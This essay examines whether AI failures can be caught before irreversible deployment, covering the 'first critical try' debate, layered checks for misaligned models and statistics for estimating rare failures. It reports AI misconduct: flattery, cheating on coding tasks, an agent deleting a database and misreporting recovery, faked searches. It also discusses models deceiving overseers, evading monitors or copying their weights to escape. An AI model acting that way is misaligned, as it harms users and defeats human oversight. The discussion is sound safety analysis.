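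The commission blamed a flawed decision process, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers and engineers were mostly following the rules. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and recorded the judgement. The next team then compared new damage with the last accepted case instead of with the original design. No single step looked reckless, and the paperwork meant to control the risk made people think it was under control. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance.

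The successful Shuttle flights were some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people thought. If the boosters had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the Shuttle on each flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 37 per cent of the time. The flights in warm weather were also little evidence that a launch in the cold would be safe.

Vaughan's account suggests that whoever renews a waiver should compare the system with its original requirement, here no erosion, and ask for new evidence each time. Thiokol began work on a better joint in 1985, while the flights continued. After the accident, NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the joint with a third O-ring, and added heaters to keep the rings warm.

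## Which AI deployments cannot be undone

After the loss of Challenger, NASA could stop flying the shuttle until it had redesigned the booster joint. An AI developer can suspend a failed system in the same way only if it still controls that system, which depends on how the developer deployed it.

In pretraining, a computer adjusts an AI model's billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples, ratings and graded tasks so that it acts as a helpful assistant. Staff and sometimes outside testers then run pre-deployment evaluations of its abilities and behaviour. If they find a fault, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the weights and train again. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, gives an example from the company's Claude models. Tests of partly trained versions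 of Claude 3.7 showed the model cheating on coding tasks, and Anthropic reduced the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning. When the results are acceptable, the developer uses the model inside the company, sells access to it over the internet, or publishes the weights.

### Four kinds of deployment

| Deployment | One-time? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted on the developer's computers | No; the developer can test the same weights and start with a few users | No, apart from what people have done with its answers |
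| Published weights | Partly; nobody can test in advance everything that others will build from them | Yes |
| Agent that acts in the outside world | Usually not; it does many similar tasks | Some of its acts are |
| System able to prevent its own correction | Yes | Yes |

A company can start withdrawing a hosted model within days, but it cannot undo decisions that people have already made on the model's advice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it praised bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later. Customer complaints can also lead a company to reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

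A developer cannot take back published weights, because anyone can copy them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers. People can also retrain a published model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Publishing a weak model is as irreversible as publishing a strong one, but it does little harm.

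An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can send messages, change files or spend money. Its operator can switch it off but can't unsend its emails. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but the entrepreneur restored it. Operators can make more of an agent's actions reversible by keeping backups, and can require a person to approve the rest. They can also learn from small failures, because agents repeat similar tasks many times.

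Only the deployment of the last kind of system in the table is fully one-time and irreversible. Such a system might copy itself to computers that its developer does not control, or disable the people and programs that watch it. Nobody could rehearse its deployment in full, because a complete rehearsal would give it a real chance to escape. No AI system is known to have permanently escaped correction, but a hosted model could do so without anyone deciding to release it, for example by copying its own weights elsewhere. Viking 1's engineers similarly lost their means of repair by accident.

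### The "first critical try"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, they will have to get such a deployment right the first time. He made the case in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which MIRI, as the institute is known, has republished. Yudkowsky returned to it on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability*, the essay about lost space probes. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, gives a shorter version. The argument has three premises:

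1. Developers can safely test an AI system only while it could not cause the disaster even if it tried.
2. The system that could cause the disaster will differ from the tested ones in ways that matter.
3. If that system does cause the disaster, nobody will be able to try again.

The methods developers use to align AI, that is, to make it pursue the goals they intend, must therefore work on the first dangerous system without having been tested on one.

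The conclusion leaves open whether the developers will fail. Yudkowsky thinks they almost certainly will with present methods, but for other reasons, chiefly how little anyone understands about what happens inside these models. He also says people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Testing a system that could not succeed

The supplement illustrates the first premise with a co-worker, Bob, whom somebody is thinking of making dictator of a country. They could first make him the mock dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. But the townspeople could still throw him out, so the trial would not show what he would do with an army.

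Testers might instead trick a weak AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is easy enough to fool. An AI that is told it has a weapon also differs from one that has built a weapon and understands how it works.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, largely accepts the premise. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Once safety depends on an AI choosing not to take a catastrophic option, nobody can check that choice directly without risking the catastrophe. The range of safe tests also shrinks as the AI becomes more capable. A system good enough at hacking, for instance, might be dangerous even to run on ordinary computers.

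Carlsmith adds that people often trust someone without having tested them in the relevant situation. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. That confidence rests on long experience of how people behave, including many who did have the chance to kill a friend, and nobody has comparable experience of powerful AI.

Unlike psychologists, developers can put identical copies of a model through a huge number of safe situations, changing one detail at a time to see which causes a bad response. They can repeat this after every change in training. Carlsmith expects that AI systems will soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in highly trusted jobs. This testing would be strong evidence about how a model behaves when it has little power, but weaker evidence about how it would behave given a real opportunity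 to take over, especially if it can tell that opportunity from a test.

### How different the dangerous system will be

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky points out that a more intelligent system has new options, both in the world and in its own reasoning, so faults may appear that weaker systems never showed. One such fault is behaving well to deceive the developers. If deception appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, he argues, about half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value.

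Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that alignment has to be right on the first critical try but argued that researchers can learn about it beforehand by building and studying small models that deceive on purpose. In his view, the later problems would matter only if researchers solved deception, and they could then study those problems too. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, commented that the "first critical try" framing played down trial and error with less dangerous systems. Marks also thought that AI systems might attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give people chances to correct them.

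Christiano also rejected the idea that AI will go from safe to dangerous in a single leap. He argued that developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, so their methods need only carry over from each model to the next. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the techniques used on GPT-5.4's immediate predecessors had to work on it, but those that worked on GPT-3 did not. One reply was that not every step has gone smoothly, since OpenAI's o3 was notorious for making false statements. Another was that the tests Anthropic relies on work partly because its models have not been capable enough to hide misbehaviour, and that this is becoming less true.

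Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, makes a similar case against the book in an essay that S.K. reproduces with critical remarks in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Mechanize sees no sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world. Mechanize argues that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, where people can see problems and fix them. It adds that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that current models have little reason to try, because they could not succeed. If so, the absence of such plots is weak evidence of how a system that could succeed would behave.

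Gradual progress helps only if each step reveals something about the next. One commenter on *Irretrievability* compared the problem to the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If ignition happens only above a certain size, a safe test of a bomb a tenth as big does not show that the full-size one is safe. But small laboratory experiments on nitrogen fusion could have checked the safety calculation. Tests on a weaker AI are similarly useful when researchers know what to measure and have a reason to think the result will hold for a stronger one. Usually, the reason is that the last few models behaved alike.

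Even a theory with an excellent record can fail outside the range in which people have tested it. The supplement gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which predicted the motions of the planets very accurately but would have failed for a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light. One of the few warnings was a tiny discrepancy between the predicted and observed orbits of Mercury.

### Whether failure would end further attempts

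*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the third premise. Carlsmith points out that almost anything can be a critical try. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could be fatally poisoned and never learn from the mistake, but the chance is so small that nobody worries. A critical try is worrying only when there is some reason to expect failure.

He then asks when an AI would be able to disempower humanity if it tried, which he calls having a decisive strategic advantage. This could happen in four ways:

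- One AI agent could take over alone.
- Several agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Many agents could disempower people by seizing power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Many agents could do so over a long period, again without coordinating.

Carlsmith thinks people can avoid the first by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system, for example with good computer security. The second is harder to avoid because the defences against a powerful AI will probably include other powerful AI systems, which might join it. Cutting off communication between them would help, but it would not prevent the third, in which a war or one system's revolt might prompt many others to act at about the same time. The fourth is easier to avoid because people would have time to notice each case and regain control.

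An objection in the supplement is that a plan for AI systems to police one another must itself work the first time. That is true of the plan as a whole. But if a disaster requires several independent systems to go wrong together, a single mistake need not be fatal, so the plan could lower the chance of failure even without a second try.

*Irretrievability* makes the same objection using the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built before the Second World War. French soldiers could learn from a lost skirmish, but France could not refight the campaign of 1940. Some commenters noticed that the example also shows that having one try does not make failure likely, because Germany had one try too and won.

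Another commenter defined a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further ones. Under this definition, an approaching asteroid mainly sets a deadline, since engineers who miss it with one rocket may have time to launch another. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence would also be one, because the system might stop people from building a replacement.

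### Catching a bad model in time

Bowman's essay proposes a way to keep failures correctable, named after the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks it unlikely that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt has worked. Bowman therefore proposes that developers build about half a dozen largely independent ways of detecting a misaligned model, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. When one method gives a warning, developers would find the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and try again.

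To evade all of these checks, a model would have to hide its intentions in both its internal workings and its written reasoning, and distinguish real opportunities from the many staged ones. Bowman considers this implausible for systems at about the level of human experts.

Adding independent checks greatly reduces the chance of deploying a misaligned model. Suppose such a model has a 1 in 4 chance of passing each check. If the checks fail independently, its chance of passing two is 1 in 16, and its chance of passing six is 1 in 4,096. If every retraining produces another misaligned model, the chance that one passes both of two checks within five attempts is about 28 per cent. With six checks, it is only about 2.4 per cent even after 100 attempts. But if there is a 1 in 20 chance that the models have some ability that defeats all six checks, the overall risk is at least 5 per cent, however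 many similar checks the developer adds.

Bowman acknowledges that, in this example, each round of retraining selects slightly for models that the checks miss, and that some kinds of misaligned model would actively try to defeat the checks. Bowman therefore recommends that a separate team build a misaligned model designed to get past every check. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many other ways for a model to be misaligned.

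Bowman does not claim that the method works for superintelligence. With systems much better than people at reasoning, retraining may no longer produce an aligned model, and a model might evade the checks in ways no human tester imagined. Bowman hopes that human-level AI researchers will have helped to find better methods by then. So the bumpers are a way to prepare for the critical try with the help of reasonably trustworthy AI assistants, but they do not remove the need for it. They also require a developer to have time to start again, perhaps repeatedly, while its competitors continue.

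### Do earlier systems teach enough?

The 2026 essay started a long exchange on LessWrong, where it was published. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said that Yudkowsky had claimed only that people will not learn enough from weaker systems, and that critics kept answering the stronger claim that people can learn nothing from them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the remaining disagreement was about how much of what people learn from one system applies to the next, and that the essay contained no argument that could settle this.

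Marks argued that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI ability, and that work with weaker systems can lower it substantially. This work includes testing, improving the world's defences and using AI to do safety research. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thought Yudkowsky's writing modelled these benefits poorly and said the essay had not changed his mind.

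Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took a position closer to Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that being a first try is a matter of degree. Sending new astronauts up in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first try, while the first flight into orbit plainly was. He listed several ways in which a powerful AI would be new:

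- It might have a different design or training from its predecessors.
- It might know that it was running a company's research and not taking a test.
- It might change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself.

Kokotajlo would put the chance of success at about two in three if there were only one critical try and developers were no more over-optimistic than people usually are. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed 44 per cent of the time. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies race ahead as planned. He says these are loose judgements. His estimate of the overall risk is lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

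He also suggested that very realistic tests could make the critical try less of a first try, and that extra layers of monitoring could make it less critical. Marks and Christiano would probably welcome both, so the disagreement is mainly about how well the measures will work before competition forces developers to proceed.

Researchers could narrow that disagreement by predicting, before each new model, which safety methods will still work on it, and publishing the results. A run of accurate predictions would support Marks, and frequent surprises would support Yudkowsky. Even a perfect record would come entirely from models that could not take over, so it would be better evidence about the next small step than about the final step to a model that could.

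### How good is the comparison with space probes?

The probes support the narrowest part of Yudkowsky's argument, that skilled people who understand the physics can still lose a one-time system. They are weaker evidence that earlier tests cannot help, given what JPL later found in bench tests of Mars Observer's valves.

A former aerospace engineer in the LessWrong discussion said that about half of the cubesats (very small satellites, often built by students) flown up to about 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. The share later fell to around 20 per cent, which the engineer credited to companies launching many copies of one design and universities buying parts that had flown before. Marks's view would predict this, since builders did better when their satellites resembled ones that had already flown. It also suggests that high failure rates are normal for new designs.

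Carlsmith's example of success on a first try is the Moon landing. NASA had prepared by landing robotic craft, and two months earlier Apollo 10's astronauts had flown the same type of lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. An equivalent rehearsal for a superintelligence would give it nearly everything it needed to take over and hold back only the last step. The rehearsal would be very informative if people could be sure of holding back that step, but a system capable enough to need the test might also be able to get past the restriction.

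In some respects, AI is easier to test than the comparison suggests. Mars Observer was a single spacecraft that had to be launched whole. A developer can run a million copies of a model, examine their internals, release the model to a few users before everyone else, and go back to an earlier version.

In other respects, the comparison understates the difficulty of deploying AI. Engineers knew the laws governing every valve on Mars Observer, but they have no comparable theory of what a large model will do. Unlike a valve, a model might also behave better when it is being watched. Engineers know something is wrong when a lost probe goes silent, whereas a misaligned model might keep giving helpful answers until it no longer needed to.

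The largest difference is what happens after a failure. In 1996 NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor with copies of most of the instruments lost on Mars Observer, and it studied the planet for nine years. NASA lost the spacecraft in November 2006, five months after controllers sent it new antenna-pointing data that was mistakenly written to the wrong part of its memory.

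## Estimating AI failure rates from limited testing

People may use an AI model billions of times after its release, so a failure too rare to appear in millions of tests can still happen often. Simple statistics give an upper limit on how common an unseen failure could be.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each use of a model fails independently with the same unknown probability p, and testers see no failures in n tests. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

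After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to distinguish the two cases. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about 3 billion tests with no failures.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that their results are independent. Testers often break the first assumption on purpose, by writing prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, and can break the second by accident. Asking 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the question, these count as only about 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per cent.

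Copies of one model also tend to fail together. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars' software mispredicted its path. If somebody finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot's refusals and posts it online, it will probably work on every copy. The 300,000 failures might then all come in one week, and the prompts people use would no longer match the mix that the testers sampled.

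In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec, calculated how much a test that finds no harmful answers should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. The lower rate was half the higher one. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 458 prompts without a harmful answer multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by ten. If it is 1 in 1,000, 520 such prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, multiply the odds by only 1.3.

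Testers can do better with attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the attack fails against a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. But testers would have to know both percentages, which means trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

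The same caution applies to agents that work through many steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives limits on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task within a set number of attempts. According to the paper, these limits depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test, and a different assumption can substantially change the permitted number of attempts.

### Software that must almost never fail

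Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators want some systems on civil aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

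Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend that Butler and Finelli fitted to these figures held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures were once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing none, so it would probably not reveal that the independence assumption was wrong. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27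 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the failures were independent. Developers who use several checks to catch a misaligned model face the same difficulty, because they can't easily measure how often all the checks fail at once.

In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure,

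P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the system will run another 1,000, and odds of about 1 in 1,000 that it will last a million. Anyone who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably last a million must be almost that confident before the test begins.

That belief could come from the maker's record, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short record gives little support. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should estimate an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance that it succeeds next time. For a safety method that has worked on ten AI models in a row, this is 11/12. Even that estimate assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten, which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about.

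Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Faster computers could simulate far more hours of operation, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to the simulator and the program that decides whether each result is correct. They also complained of being quoted as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, when their point was that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

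### Starting from a stated belief

Driverless cars are the best-studied modern case. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by the 3/n rule the cars would have to travel 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

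Engineers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge when they estimate its failure rate. But they may have to invent details they don't know, such as the exact probability of every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The engineers state only one belief, for example that they are 90 per cent sure the car meets its design target. The method then uses the detailed beliefs that fit this statement and make the car look least safe.

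Let θ be the confidence that the engineers start with, ε the target failure rate, p the higher rate that they want to rule out, and c the confidence that they need at the end. The number of miles without a death is then approximately

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set the target at 100 times safer than human drivers and asked for 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Engineers need 69 million miles of driving if they are 90 per cent sure at the start that the car meets the target, and 476 million, more than in the RAND calculation, if they are only 10 per cent sure. The method never supports a claim stronger than the target, however far the cars drive.

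Some of this evidence loses its value when the software changes. Suppose a company replaces a version that has driven its 69 million miles. The new version needs about 19 million miles of its own if engineers are 99 per cent sure that it is no worse. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed when they were confident in its design. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reaches a similar result for cars that move to new conditions. In its example, 200 clean driving scenarios in the new conditions give 84 per cent confidence, and adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises this only to 90 per cent.

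*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends it to failures that nobody can classify with certainty, by calculating the confidence under each possible classification and keeping the lowest. AI developers have the same classification problem because they often use another model to judge whether an answer was harmful.

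It is less clear what a developer's starting belief would be based on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for cars it could be based on a simple backup system that engineers can check by ordinary means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The filters that developers put around a language model are often language models themselves, so engineers can't check them the same way.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

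A test in which nothing goes wrong still contains information if testers measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their method has four steps:

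1. They take a few hundred or a thousand prompts and find the elicitation probability p of each. For a fixed piece of harmful text, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Otherwise they have to sample many answers.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
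4. They extend the line. The riskiest of n prompts should have a score near the point where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and they convert this back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many quantities, the highest values in a large sample become rarer in this regular way as they increase.

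For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same, giving 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, although the testers may not have seen any harmful answers.

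Small probabilities also add up across users. If prompts have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. For a million prompts with a probability of one in a million each, that chance is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes and models, the share was 72 per cent and the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very wrong. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

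The researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when the forecasts mattered most.

These checks covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the prompts for both came from the same source. Real users change their behaviour, and attackers adapt to what works. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the line fails if prompts become rare more slowly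 than assumed as their risk increases, or if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. A better forecasting method can't fix the second problem, since the common prompts may provide no information about the rare kind.

One approach is to fine-tune the model so that forecasts of its failure rate come true, while blocking changes that would do this by making the model riskier. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The developer needs examples of the rare prompts during training, so the method helps with dangers that someone has already thought of.

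Another approach is to make failures happen more often and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version and sampled answers from it. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe one. An answer that the unsafe model is 10,000 times more likely to give counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. This method needs far fewer samples, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that provoking many severe failures could itself be dangerous.

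An estimated failure rate applies to one model and one mix of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of how often 12 models would give replies that use extreme amounts of computing, and these estimates varied widely with both the model and the prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to test its models on a realistic mix of prompts by taking them from its own users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million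 conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54 per cent of the time on the same categories. The replays compared less well with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays' predictions were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall, partly because many rates had barely changed.

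Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. An automated search of the replays would also have found this behavior before the release in which it first appeared, though it was fairly common and so easy to find.

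Agents are harder to replay, because testers can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the outside world, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of how real tools had responded. A judge model shown one real and one simulated run picked the simulated one as real 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the simulator didn't have those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

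The replays, like any sample, can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. The replays also test the new model only on requests that people made to the old one. If the new model can do something that the old one couldn't, people will ask it for new things that the replays don't include.

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a company's figures, at least for chat.

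### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

All of these methods need a finished model. Before training a large model, developers also try to predict it from small ones, much as shipbuilders use a towing tank. The quantity that they predict best is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Over a wide range it follows a curve of the form

L = L₀ + kC^(−α),

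where C is the amount of computing used in training and L₀, k and α are constants that developers find from small runs. Suppose the part of the loss above L₀ is 1.00 in a run with a 10,000th of the planned computing, and falls by a fifth for each tenfold increase. The full run is four such steps away, so that part should end at 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss in this way, from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the computing power. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning task, OpenAI's larger earlier models had done worse than its smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

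The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while a particular ability changes a lot. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

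Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model earns credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

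In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that models stayed at chance level on some tasks until their training loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. That value was about the same for models of different sizes, which suggests that loss predicts when such an ability will appear better than size does.

Both sides can accept these results, and their remaining dispute is mostly practical. The all-or-nothing score is often what matters for safety, because a cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if one step fails. Testers could anticipate the ability to carry out such an attack by measuring each step separately, but only if somebody had worked out the steps beforehand. Engineers testing a spacecraft have the same problem with faults that nobody has imagined.

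Size has also become a poorer guide to a model's abilities. Since about 2024, developers have gained much of their improvement from further training on graded tasks and from letting models reason for longer, neither of which the loss curve covers. Forecasters now often extrapolate abilities directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Such a trend can be steady for a broad average and still give little warning of when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

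### How driverless cars collected their evidence

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not prove driverless cars safe before people began to use them. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles, and in 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that releasing the cars early might save more lives in the long run because they would improve faster, but that public anger over a crash could stop the industry.

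Waymo collected its miles by putting cars into service before it had that proof. It began with a person behind the wheel, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and added other cities as its record grew. After the two cars hit the pickup truck, the company corrected the software across its fleet and continued the service. According to Fortune in November 2026, Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles and shows 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

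The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. At the average American rates for 2013, human drivers would cause about 208 injuries and three deaths over 270 million miles, so a large drop in injuries is easy to detect, but a drop in deaths could be luck. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, including one in San Francisco in 2025 in which a speeding car ran into stopped traffic. A single death, whoever caused it, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The company also collected the miles in a few cities with many versions of its software, a problem that Zhao and colleagues studied.

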